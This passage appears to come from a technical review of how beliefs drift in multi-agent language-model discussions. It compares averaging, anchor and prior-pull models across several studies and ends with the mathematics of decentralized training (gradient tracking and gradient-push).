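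### Beliefs that leave the starting range

Averaging can't produce beliefs outside the starting range. Pokharel and Dantu looked for such beliefs in groups of three agents arranged in a one-way ring. Each agent ranked possible diseases for a set of symptoms and gave them probabilities, then revised its answer five times after seeing its own and its neighbour's previous answers. They ran ten cases three times with each of three models, for a total of 90 runs.

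In one Llama 3.1 70B run on a COVID case, the agents began with nearly identical beliefs, so averaging would have left them almost unchanged, but confidence in COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. In 77 per cent of all Llama runs, at least one agent's confidence in the correct disease moved more than 0.10 outside the range of starting values. The same happened in 23 per cent of Qwen3-32B runs and 27 per cent of gpt-oss-20b runs.

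The results depend heavily on the cut-off of 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.02, about three quarters of each model's runs left the range. In each run, three agents have five chances each to leave the range, so small random errors will often be enough to push one outside it. Llama's average margin of 0.22 is harder to attribute to chance, although its answers also varied more from round to round than the other two models' answers.

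Pokharel and Dantu attribute the drift to the hidden anchor described earlier, which they never observe directly. Their least-squares fit gives the strength of the pull and the product of that strength and the anchor, so they divide the product by the strength to estimate the anchor. The estimate is unreliable when the strength is close to zero.

In their main test, they predict the changes from round to round in an unseen run. They score the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always predicting the mean change, and negative for worse ones.

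| Model | DeGroot, fitted runs | Anchor, fitted runs | DeGroot, unseen runs | Friedkin–Johnsen, unseen runs | Anchor, unseen runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

On the runs used for fitting, the anchor model fits best by a wide margin for all three language models. This is expected because it has 126 separate targets, one for each agent on each of the 42 diseases, and a run supplies only five changes per target. On unseen runs, it keeps a clear advantage only for Llama.

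The anchor model's average of −0.94 for gpt-oss-20b exaggerates its failure, because almost all of it comes from one case (COVID, at −9.43). Without that case the anchor model averages about zero, which is still worse than the 0.14 for DeGroot averaging. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss-20b's deliberation is essentially linear consensus. That conclusion is too strong, because the linear rules leave almost nine tenths of the variation in gpt-oss-20b's changes unexplained.

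The unseen runs repeat the same cases, so the test measures whether agents given the same symptoms tend toward the same answers each time. It doesn't show that anchors carry over to new symptoms. For the Llama COVID case, Pokharel and Dantu report two very different scores on unseen runs, 0.81 and −0.12. The lower score apparently comes from running the rule forward from the opening answers instead of correcting it after every round.

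The anchors don't reliably represent the right diagnosis. The evidence of an anchor was strongest for Llama, but its groups finished with the correct disease ranked first in only 43 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for each of the other models.

### Groups that behaved more like averagers

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose a question that a model has little information to answer: "What kind of person is Noah?" Five agents each started with a different stance, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and exchanged short messages for 20 rounds. A separate model scored the sentiment of each message.

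With five DeepSeek V3 agents, the DeGroot rule left a total error of only 0.0087. This appears to be the sum of squares that the fit minimises. If so, the typical error on the sentiment scale is about 0.01 for DeepSeek V3 and about 0.11 for Mistral Large, which had the worst fit.

He and colleagues did not test the weights on unseen discussions. A small error in the predicted *values* is also weaker evidence for the weights than it appears, because every averaging rule predicts the next round almost perfectly once agents agree and stop moving. In the COVID case, the anchor model scored 0.99 on values but −0.12 on changes. DeepSeek's result is good evidence that nothing kept pushing the group after it settled, but much weaker evidence of how the agents weighted one another before then.

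The average can also drift when agents closely follow DeGroot averaging. In a group of five different models, the fitted DeGroot weights give Mistral Large a total received weight of 1.70, Qwen2.5 1.66 and Llama 3.3 only 0.44. The influence vector calculated from these weights gives Mistral Large 36 per cent of the influence and Llama 3.3 only 9 per cent. If the five stances correspond to 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, these weights move the average from 50 to 46.4. The drift is modest because the two most influential agents happened to start near the middle.

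These individual weights are unreliable. In the Friedkin–Johnsen version of the same experiment, where the prompt also included the agents' opening messages, DeepSeek's weight on Qwen2.5 was zero instead of 0.76. The change in the prompt may explain some of this difference, but it is also hard to tell which agent another is following when their values move together.

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, also find Friedkin–Johnsen updating adequate for multiple-choice questions. Under this rule, the group's final belief is a weighted mixture of its members' starting beliefs. But with GPT-5.4 Mini the fitted weights change from question to question, and agents that are more confident than their peers tend to get more influence. Weights fitted to one question therefore can't be used to forecast the drift on another. If every question gets its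 own weights, the rule can fit many different outcomes within the range of the starting beliefs.

Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues ran a test that doesn't require fitting the social weights in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*. They asked groups of 12 and 23 gpt-oss-120b agents to identify which of three films their clues described. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a private clue, such as a word describing the film's theme, and updated its probabilities. It then saw its neighbours' probabilities and updated again.

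Firsova and colleagues tested a rule that combines a Bayesian update on the clue with a geometric average of the neighbours' beliefs. Taking this average is equivalent to averaging the log-odds between any two films instead of the probabilities. The researchers gave all neighbours equal weight and estimated each clue's strength by showing it to the model in a fresh conversation. The agents' beliefs stayed close to the rule's predictions, and the gap didn't widen over the rounds.

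Nobody adjusted the social weights to match the discussions, so this agreement is stronger evidence than an equally close match from fitted weights would be. Still, the clues eventually pointed to *Pulp Fiction*, so many sensible rules would have led to the same answer, and the published comparison includes no rival rule. The method also treats any bias in how the model reads an ambiguous clue as part of the evidence, so such a bias could move the group without appearing as a separate influence.

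### Group size, task and prompt

| Study | Agents per group | Task | Instruction to the agents | What predicted the discussions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probine and colleagues | 30 or 60 | Contested public issues | Justify a position from the assigned stance and others' posts | Pull toward a shared opinion, on unseen runs |
| Pokharel and Dantu | 3 | Medical diagnosis | Reconsider after reading one other answer | Hidden anchor for Llama only, on unseen runs |
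| He and colleagues | 5 | Character of an unknown person | Combine others' messages with previous opinions | DeGroot averaging for DeepSeek V3, on the fitted discussion |
| Firsova and colleagues | 12 or 23 | Identifying a film from clues | Revise in light of neighbours' beliefs | Rule chosen in advance, with new evidence each round |

Group size probably does not explain the disagreement. Pokharel and Dantu's groups were the smallest, and some of them left the starting range, while Probine and colleagues found about the same pull with 30 agents as with 60.

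The task is a better candidate explanation. A model's training data includes plenty about vaccines and symptoms that could pull its answers in some direction, but nothing about Noah. The prompt may matter as much, since He and colleagues more or less told their agents to average. The models also differ. DeGroot averaging fits both tested sizes of Llama 3.1 poorly, as well as Llama 3.3, which came fourth of five in He and colleagues' comparison. No study here varied task, prompt and model separately, so we can't tell from the fits how much each contributes.

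### What a fitted pull may contain

All nine of Probine and colleagues' pull targets are positive, on the side of agreement with the statement under discussion. This may be because the models hold those views, because they tend to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains, or because the scoring favours agreement. When Probine and colleagues rated 100 of Llama's climate posts themselves, they found that the automatic scores identified strong agreement well but were noisier for sceptical posts. The switch from scoring prompts to scoring posts, mentioned earlier, may also make the fit understate the weight on the starting value.

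Comparing each statement with its negation can separate a model's view from its tendency to agree, much as the true and false claims did in Chuang and colleagues' experiment. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) applied this comparison to two-agent discussions of twelve topics with six models. The pull toward the model's own view was the best single predictor of opinion changes for every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tendency to agree was about as strong as this pull, so some of the pull that Probine and colleagues found in the same model could reflect a tendency to agree. That tendency was close to zero for GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and negative for Qwen2.5 7B. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the other agent's opinion mattered about as much as the model's own view or more, partly because these models'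 opinions moved little overall.

Converting numbers to text and back can also create a pull. Akbar and colleagues gave their agents an update rule with no pull toward a shared opinion, but their Llama 4 Scout group drifted because of biased readings. A least-squares fit to that group would very likely show a strong pull toward zero.

Because Akbar and colleagues set each agent's stubbornness, they could also check whether an analysis of the conversations recovers it. The estimates ranked the agents correctly by stubbornness for all four models but were too low. A true value of 4 was estimated at 2.5 to 3.8, and a true value of 1 at 0.3 to 0.5. Such estimates may therefore be more reliable for ranking agents by stubbornness than for measuring how stubborn each one is.

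Even without such distortions, different behaviour can produce the same fitted weights. An agent that always moves halfway to its neighbour's value makes the same average move as one that copies the neighbour half the time, so least squares gives both a weight of ½, but the copying agent causes much more random drift. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) therefore fits a rule with separate terms for partial averaging, random error and outright copying.

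The fitted weight on an agent's own value doesn't necessarily reflect a lasting internal opinion. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) reports that the coupling between its agents seems to depend only on the text currently in the prompt. If so, deleting an agent's earlier messages from the prompt could change this weight without any change to the model.

Drift depends as much on how long the pull lasts as on how strong it is. Probine and colleagues assume that the pull stays constant, whereas Brockers and colleagues let it fade and find that it usually fades within a few exchanges. A constant pull that takes 30 per cent of every update leaves 3 per cent of the distance between the starting average and the target after ten rounds. If the same pull halves in strength each round, about 51 per cent of that distance remains, however long the agents keep talking.

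## Experiments that change one input or remove the discussion

Researchers can infer the causes of drift by fitting rules to finished discussions. A more direct method is to change one input, such as a neighbour's number or the group's starting average, and see how the outcome changes. Some researchers have also removed the discussion to see what the agents do alone.

### Changing one neighbour's number

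Yang showed a model one neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varied that opinion across the scale and recorded the model's revised opinion each time. The "coupling gain" is the slope of the line through the results. If an agent at 50 moves to 41 after reading 20 and to 59 after reading 80, its gain is 18/60, or 0.3. The gain is zero if the agent ignores its neighbour and one if it copies the neighbour's opinion.

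The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. Rewording the prompt made little difference. The gain was also similar whether the number came from a neighbour or had no social source (0.47 against 0.50 for DeepSeek, 0.11 against 0.09 for Claude), so it measures how a model responds to a number in its prompt rather than social influence in particular.

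Differences in gain can cause drift when a group mixes models. Suppose a Claude agent starts at 80 and a DeepSeek agent at 20. If Claude keeps moving 15 per cent of the way toward DeepSeek in each round and DeepSeek keeps moving 43 per cent of the way toward Claude, they agree on about 64 instead of their starting average of 50.

However, measuring the gain can't reveal a prior pull. If the agent at 50 also lowered every answer by 10 points, it would move to 31 and 49 instead of 41 and 59, and the gain would still be 0.3.

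### Changing the starting average

To look for a prior pull, Yang started groups at different averages and regressed the final average on the starting one. If groups that start at 20, 50 and 80 finish where they started, the slope is one. If they all finish at 35, the slope is zero. If they finish at 30, 45 and 60, the slope is a half, as it would be if each group moved halfway from its starting average to a target of 40.

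The slope has to be interpreted together with the mean change. If groups with starting averages of 20, 50 and 80 finish at 30, 60 and 90, the slope is one even though every average rose by 10 points. If they all finish at 50, the mean change is zero even though the final averages no longer depend on the starting ones. When the experimenter assigns starting values at random, unequal influence scatters the results around the line but doesn't lower the expected slope.

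The table gives the mean change in the average, in points, over five runs for each combination of model and claim.

| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Social media | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
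| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On the first four claims, which Yang treats as debatable, the slopes were close to one and no average moved by more than 1.5 points. These small shifts aren't all chance, since the 95 per cent intervals for Claude and GPT-5.5 exclude zero on all four claims. On the two settled questions, the averages for Claude and GPT-5.5 moved by 27 to 46 points, while Gemini's held steady even on whether the Earth is flat. DeepSeek's vaccine groups clearly drifted, falling by 6.5 points with a margin of 1.8, although Yang counts them as averaging too.

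Claude's slope on the flat-Earth claim was −0.07. Its groups started at about 48 on average and finished at about 2, the same answer Claude gives when asked alone, so the discussion had no visible effect on where they ended.

A group whose agents never change their numbers would also have a slope of one and no drift, so this test can't by itself show that the agents are averaging. In other runs, agents that exchanged numbers did move closer together. When every agent heard all the others, the final spread was 0.2 points for Claude and 3.6 for DeepSeek.

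### Facts with answers in the middle of the scale

The flat-Earth result could also come from the limit of the scale. The model's answer is at the bottom, where agents can't go any lower, and this can distort an average without any pull from the model's prior. Yang therefore repeated the test with three percentages well inside the scale: how much of the Earth's surface is covered by water (about 71), how much of the human body is water (60) and how much of air is oxygen (21). Groups started at 15 or 90. If both groups finish near 71 on the first question, one must have risen and the other fallen, which a limit at one end can't explain.

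| Model | Slope, water on Earth | Slope, water in the body | Slope, oxygen in air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen's groups reached the model's own answer from both starting averages on all three questions. A slope of 0.72 means groups that started 75 points apart finished 54 points apart, so the GPT-5.5 and Claude groups moved only partly away from their starting average on the body-water question. DeepSeek's groups averaged on the first two questions but not reliably on the third. Each slope comes from only three runs, and some results varied widely between them.

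Yang uses these tests to reinterpret Chuang and colleagues' finding that groups move toward the accepted answer. According to Yang, the original result mixes genuine averaging on debatable claims with a pull toward the models' prior beliefs on settled ones. But Chuang and colleagues used only topics with known answers, so Yang's debatable claims extend their experiment rather than correct it. Yang also used newer models, which exchanged numbers instead of tweets. Yang's results support the earlier suspicion that much of the movement toward the truth would happen without persuasion, and they show that some models don't move toward it at all.

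Dhayalkar ran a similar regression on smaller models. The simulations had 10,000 agents and used the models' measured responses to single messages instead of running the models themselves. They started at averages of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and ran for 30 rounds. The slope was close to zero for the two smallest Qwen2.5 models and for Llama 3.1 8B, and between 0.17 and 0.49 for four others. These agents also exchanged only numbers, but three of the four claims they considered were plainly true or false, so the low slopes are consistent with Yang's results on settled facts.

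The slope also depends on how long the groups talk. Yang's derivation assumes that agents keep giving weight to their starting values, which makes the slope settle at a fixed level. But Yang found that Claude and GPT-5.5 gave their starting values a weight of at most 0.08. With no such weight, a steady pull of 2 per cent per round gives a slope of 0.92 after four rounds and 0.20 after eighty. A slope near one in a short run therefore rules out a strong pull but not a weak one.

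If the pull comes from a model's own views, changing those views should change where its groups end up. Brockers and colleagues tested this with five versions of the Mixtral model, each trained further on 725 Telegram messages expressing a different level of agreement about climate change. The more agreement a version's training messages expressed, the higher the value its opinion moved toward in discussion. The version trained on strong disagreement moved toward disagreement, which no other model did on this topic. The prompts also assigned each version the stance it had been trained on, but the same prompts had a much weaker effect on the original Mixtral.

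### One neighbour and a group

Yang found that the drift can't be calculated by measuring each model's response to one neighbour and putting the results into a weight matrix, because the response changes with the setting. When five neighbours instead of one stated the same number, the gain rose from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5. When a single neighbour wrote an argument instead of a number, the gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 but fell from 0.43 to 0.27 for DeepSeek.

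The largest reversal came when a group argued in text. Claude and GPT-5.5 moved about a fifth of the way toward the group, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen hardly moved. Yang then ran groups of six that exchanged text for four rounds. The Claude groups and the GPT-5.5 groups each nearly reached agreement, with mean final spreads of 3 and 5 points. Groups of the other three models stayed 59 to 76 points apart, including those of DeepSeek, the model that had responded most to a single number.

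Across sixteen models, including eleven with open weights, the response to a group's text predicted the final spread fairly well (a correlation of −0.70). Models that responded more to one neighbour's number tended to respond less to a group, though this could be chance (a rank correlation of −0.48 over fifteen models, p = 0.07).

If the negative relation is real, it is evidence against any rule that adds up the influences of separate neighbours, including DeGroot and bounded-confidence averaging. Under such rules, an agent that responds to one neighbour must also respond to several neighbours who agree with each other.

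The free-text experiment measures spread, so it does not show whether the average changed. The groups that hardly moved would pass the slope test only because their agents kept their opinions.

### Removing the discussion

Keshmirian and colleagues' comparison of solo and group ratings had no control for repeated reflection. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) included one in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*. Ten agents with different personas discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. In each round they wrote a statement, read everyone else's and filled in a six-item questionnaire, which gave an opinion from −1 to 1. Agents in the control answered the same questionnaire 20 times and could see their own earlier opinions, but did not write or read statements.

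The table gives the standard deviation of the agents' opinions, which started at 0.47. Some of the control values come from the differences that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report.

| Model | After 20 rounds alone | After 20 rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
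| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Claude Opus 5's agents converged just as closely without the discussion. Without this comparison, their convergence during the discussion would have looked like social influence. GPT-4.1's agents moved apart without the discussion, so comparing how far apart they were at its start and end understates how much it drew them together.

Discussion had a larger effect when the personas were strongly committed, with five agents for subsidies and five against. Every agent of the five models tested stayed on its assigned side when alone, but only 60 per cent of Claude Opus 5's agents did so in discussion. Their mean displacement was 0.51 in discussion, compared with 0.26 in the control.

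These measures of spread and individual movement put an upper limit on the drift but don't show its actual size, because a collective average can't move farther than its members move on average. With committed personas, the limit is 0.16 for GPT-4.1 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 5, or 8 and 26 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average may not have changed, since agents on opposite sides could have moved toward each other by equal amounts.

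Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report the average of one subgroup, which for GPT-4.1 is enough to estimate how far the average of all ten agents moved. The average of the five supporters of subsidies rose from 0.67 to 0.91. If the reported mean displacement of 0.16 describes the same runs, the supporters account for at least 0.12 of it, and the five opponents moved by at most 0.08 on average. The average of all ten therefore rose by between 0.08 and 0.16. The discussion may not have caused this rise, since GPT-4.1's agents moved slightly more when alone.

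The other evidence about averages comes from the fitted rules. For Gemini 3.7 Flash in the main discussions, a rule with a common drift toward −0.29, or about 36 on a scale from 0 to 100, fitted four of the five runs best. The assigned opinions averaged zero, or 50, so a group that reached this value would have drifted by about 14 points. When the topic changed to a four-day working week, a different rule fitted Gemini best.

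Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also ran groups in which every agent started at zero. Averaging can't move a group that already agrees, so any shift in the group's average would have had another cause. However, they report only the final spread of the agents' values, not the average.

Their control removes the writing as well as the reading, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A model that changed its opinion by writing statements would therefore appear to have changed through discussion.

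Dhayalkar used a simpler control, a prompt that asked the model to reconsider its estimate without showing it a peer's message. For Llama 3.1 8B, 41 per cent of the answers given after a peer's message lay outside the range of the two stated values. Only 4 per cent of all answers lay outside that range in the direction opposite to the one the model moved when it reconsidered alone. Much of what looks like an odd response to a peer may therefore be a response to being asked again.

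### Small errors between belief and text

Some of Akbar and colleagues' groups drifted because errors built up as beliefs passed through text. The topic was a choice between rail and roads in a fictional town, invented so that no model would have a prior opinion on it. A fixed formula updated the beliefs and would have kept the average at 0.50 if there had been no misreadings. The table gives the consensus that twenty easily persuaded agents reached, where 0 means full support for roads.

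| Model | How beliefs changed in passing through text | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Exaggerated in both directions | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Exaggerated in both directions | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exaggerated only on the side of roads | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Shifted toward roads at every level | 0.01 |

The Claude agents turned a mild belief of 0.35 into comments that listeners read as 0.24, but they passed on support for rail fairly accurately.

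The formula shows why such errors grow so large. Each comment pulls a listener toward the value the listener reads in it, and a weaker pull draws the listener back to its own starting belief. In this condition, the first pull is about 33 times as strong as the second. The average stops moving only when the two pulls balance, so a constant misreading shifts the average by about 33 times its own size. Reading every comment as 0.015 too low would move the average from 0.50 to almost zero.

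The same error would move stubborn agents much less. At the setting Akbar and colleagues used for their most committed camps, the pull back is about five times as strong as the pull toward a comment, so the error would displace a group of such agents by only 0.003. With all four models, groups that mixed stubborn and persuadable agents finished close to the values the formula predicts.

Akbar and colleagues also calibrated the reading model's confidence using 100 comments that a person had rated. This calibration moves overconfident readings toward 0.5, whether they are above or below it, so it can't remove a consistent bias toward higher or lower readings.

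A slope test would probably classify Llama's drift as a prior pull, meaning a pull toward the model's own opinion, because its groups would likely finish near zero from many different starts. But the model has no opinion about an invented town. A control without discussion could separate a prior pull from accumulated reading errors, because agents that read no comments can't accumulate those errors but can still be pulled toward their own opinion.

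### Adding fixed agents

If one agent in a DeGroot group never moves, the whole group ends at that agent's value, however large the group is. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) tested how quickly this happens with language models. In groups of 50 Llama 3.2 agents, the researchers fixed zero to ten agents at 2 on a scale from −2 to 2 and started the rest at −1, 0 or 1. In each of ten rounds, every agent read all the other agents' opinions and reasons and could move by at most one step.

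The table gives the mean shift among the agents that were free to move. The plain averaging column gives the shift calculated for agents that start at an average of zero and adopt the mean of the whole group in every round.

| Fixed agents | Friedkin–Johnsen | Plain averaging | AI safety rules | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
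| 2 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.65 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.79 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

Berjawi and colleagues conclude that exchanges in language amplify the influence of a minority. This conclusion depends on their baseline, in which every free agent puts half its weight on its starting value. They chose that weight without fitting it to the model. In every condition with fixed agents, the agents discussing AI safety moved less than they would have under plain averaging.

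In the first row, which has no fixed agents, the average rose by 0.66 to 0.78 on three of the four topics, equivalent to 17 to 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The agents came to favour vaccine mandates, stricter immigration policy and climate action. This combination looks more like a tendency to agree with the statement than a political position. The fixed agents always pushed in the same direction, so their effect is hard to separate from this drift. Berjawi and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with agents fixed at −2.

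*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) describes a similar shift in Llama agents when only 30 per cent started on the positive side. When the two camps mixed freely, agreement became the most common position, although averaging would have favoured the initial majority. Whether the shift occurred depended on the model.

Fixed agents had much less effect on the average in Dhayalkar's simulations. Holding a tenth of the agents at 0.95 moved the final average by at most 0.15. If the others had moved halfway toward one random neighbour per round, those starting at 0.5 would have risen by about 0.35 in the same 30 rounds. The fixed agents' main effect was to prevent consensus. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs ending in consensus fell from 100 per cent to zero.

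The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Berjawi and colleagues' agents read reasons, while Dhayalkar's simulated agents received one number at a time without reasons. Berjawi and colleagues' fixed agents also pushed in the direction the model was already drifting on most topics, while in Dhayalkar's experiment the models' own drift often opposed the fixed agents.

### Adding specialist models

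Adding agents that run on different models changes the range of opinions and can make influence unequal. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, had 48 agents judge whether medical statements were correct. When all the agents ran on one general model and differed only in their assigned roles, such as chemist or mathematician, the share holding the most common answer changed by 0.03 to 0.04 over ten rounds. When the group included models trained for particular fields, that share rose by 0.17 to 0.19.

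Part of this difference comes from the starting points. The specialist groups began with about 70 per cent of agents giving the most common answer, while most of the role-playing groups began in complete agreement, so their agreement could not increase. Some agents in the specialist groups consistently had more influence than others, but which agent was speaking explained only 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in influence.

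When agents answer yes or no, a growing majority implies drift in the group's average. If 70 per cent say yes and the rest then join them, the average moves from 0.7 to 1. Savcisens and colleagues, however, count agreement on any answer, so moves toward "correct" and moves toward "incorrect" both raise their measure. In an average over many statements, these moves could cancel out.

### Why the results on debatable topics conflict

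In Yang's groups, the average moved by no more than 1.5 points on debatable claims. Yazici and colleagues' groups differed from the DeGroot forecast by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and where they ended depended more on the topic than on where they started. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Yang's slope test | Yazici and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What agents exchange | Numbers from 0 to 100 | Short texts |
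| Models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Agents per group | 6 to 10 | 20 |
| Rounds | Few | 80 |
| Source of the measured value | The agent's own number | Another model's score of the text |

Numbers may turn the task into arithmetic, while texts contain arguments that bring out a model's own opinion. There is good evidence that the form of a message matters. Yang's models responded differently to numbers and arguments, and Akbar and colleagues' groups drifted because of the conversion to text. Even the words around a number can have a large effect. In Dhayalkar's simulations, Qwen2.5-7B finished at an average of 0.76 when peers stated their estimates neutrally and 0.48 when they stated the same estimates very confidently. But the results on settled facts show that numbers don't guarantee averaging.

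The choice of model is another plausible explanation. In Brockers and colleagues' text discussions between two agents, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast changed their opinions much less than the smaller open models did. A difference between model families is less likely to be the full explanation, because the model that averaged most faithfully in Yang's study and the agents in Yazici and colleagues' study all belong to the Gemini family, though to different generations.

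The number of rounds could account for part of the gap. A steady pull toward zero that lowers an average from 50 to 49 in five rounds would lower it to 36 in eighty. Some of the small shifts for Claude and GPT-5.5 could therefore become large over more rounds. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose largest shift on a debatable claim was 0.3 points, the same calculation gives a fall of about 5 points, far short of a typical miss of 32.

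Scoring errors are harder to assess. Yang avoids them because the agents report the numbers themselves, but in the study by Yazici and colleagues, a scorer that misjudged texts about bitcoin or veganism could have produced some of the measured drift.

One experiment could separate these explanations. It would use two topics, bitcoin and remote work, the second of which appears in both studies, and start groups at averages of 20, 50 and 80. Half of the groups would exchange numbers and half would exchange texts for 80 rounds. Each agent would also give a private rating every round, which the software would then delete from the conversation, as Brockers and colleagues do. Another set of agents would write texts but read only their own.

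If the form of the message is responsible, the private ratings should have a lower slope in the text groups than in the number groups from early on. If the number of rounds is responsible, both slopes should start near one and fall together. If the scoring is responsible, the scores should drift but the private ratings should not. Running every experiment with both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash would test whether the choice of model matters. If the agents that read only their own texts drift as far as the others, any remaining pull comes from the model's own opinion or its own writing; otherwise, it depends on reading what others wrote.

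## Models that average parameters or train on each other's outputs

In the experiments so far, agents changed their answers while the underlying models stayed the same. Models can also influence one another during training, by averaging their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or by learning from text that other models generated.

### Learning and averaging at the same time

In decentralized training, each machine has its own copy of a model and its own data. In every round it takes a learning step that reduces its loss (its error on its own data), then averages the result with its neighbours' copies. Write θⱼ(t) for machine j's parameters, gⱼ(t) for the gradient of its loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and α for the step size. The rule is

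θᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(θⱼ(t) − αgⱼ(t)).

Taking the mean over all n machines, with cⱼ again the sum of column j, gives

θ̄(t+1) = (1/n) Σⱼ cⱼ(θⱼ(t) − αgⱼ(t)).

Under doubly stochastic weights every cⱼ is one, so

θ̄(t+1) = θ̄(t) − (α/n) Σⱼ gⱼ(t).

The averaging does not change the mean parameters, and the learning steps move them by the unweighted mean of the gradients. The mean should move here, because that is how the models learn, so the error to look for is movement toward the wrong objective.

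Merely row-stochastic weights cause that error. Multiplying each machine's update by its influence πᵢ and adding up gives

Σᵢ πᵢθᵢ(t+1) = Σᵢ πᵢθᵢ(t) − α Σᵢ πᵢgᵢ(t),

so the machines reduce an influence-weighted sum of their losses. Morral and colleagues prove that, with suitably shrinking steps, the machines agree with probability one and approach points where the gradient of this weighted sum is zero.

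Suppose the three agents in French's line are machines, each with a single parameter, and their losses are ½(θ − 90)², ½(θ − 50)² and ½(θ − 10)². The unweighted sum of the losses is smallest at 50, but with equal splitting the machines converge to 55.71. This is the same number as before, but it now depends on their data instead of their starting values, so they would reach it even if all three started at zero.

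Unequal influence does no harm if every machine's loss is smallest at the same point, and it can be useful when some machines have more data and should count for more. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of giving machines the intended weights. One multiplies their losses by those weights, and the other uses a row-stochastic matrix whose influence vector matches the weights. Both methods have the same objective, and the paper derives conditions under which the matrix method converges faster.

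Uneven participation can weight an average in unintended ways. In federated averaging, a server repeatedly averages the models of whichever devices take part in a round. Chen and colleagues note that the result is generally biased toward devices that take part more often.

### Gradient tracking and gradient-push

Some error can remain even with doubly stochastic weights, because each machine calculates its gradient at its own parameters, not at the mean. Suppose machine A's loss is ½(θ − 80)² and machine B's is (3/2)(θ − 20)². Their sum is smallest at θ = 35. If each machine gives its own copy a weight of ¾ and the step size is 0.1, they settle at 40.9 and 33.0, with a mean of 37.0. With a step size of 0.01, the mean is 35.2, but training takes longer.

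**Gradient tracking** removes this error without shrinking the steps. Each machine keeps an estimate yᵢ of the average gradient, starts it at its own gradient, and updates it by

yᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ(t) + gᵢ(t+1) − gᵢ(t).

Each machine then uses its estimate yᵢ in place of its own gradient gᵢ in its learning step. When the weights are doubly stochastic, the mean of the estimates always equals the mean of the gradients, so the machines can settle on a shared value only where the mean gradient is zero, which in the example is 35. This method requires the machines to exchange gradient estimates as well as parameters.

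Gradient tracking doesn't correct unequal influence, though. Under row-stochastic weights, the same recursion preserves the influence-weighted sum of the gradients, and Liu, Kong and colleagues use this property to reach their weighted objective. In French's line, tracking with equal splitting would still lead to 55.71.

**Gradient-push** does correct it, by adding learning steps to push-sum, the method that recovers an exact average from one-way messages. Each machine calculates its gradient at the ratio of its two running totals and subtracts the learning step from the first total. Passing shares between machines doesn't change the sum of the first totals, so the sum changes only by −αΣⱼgⱼ, which weights every machine equally.

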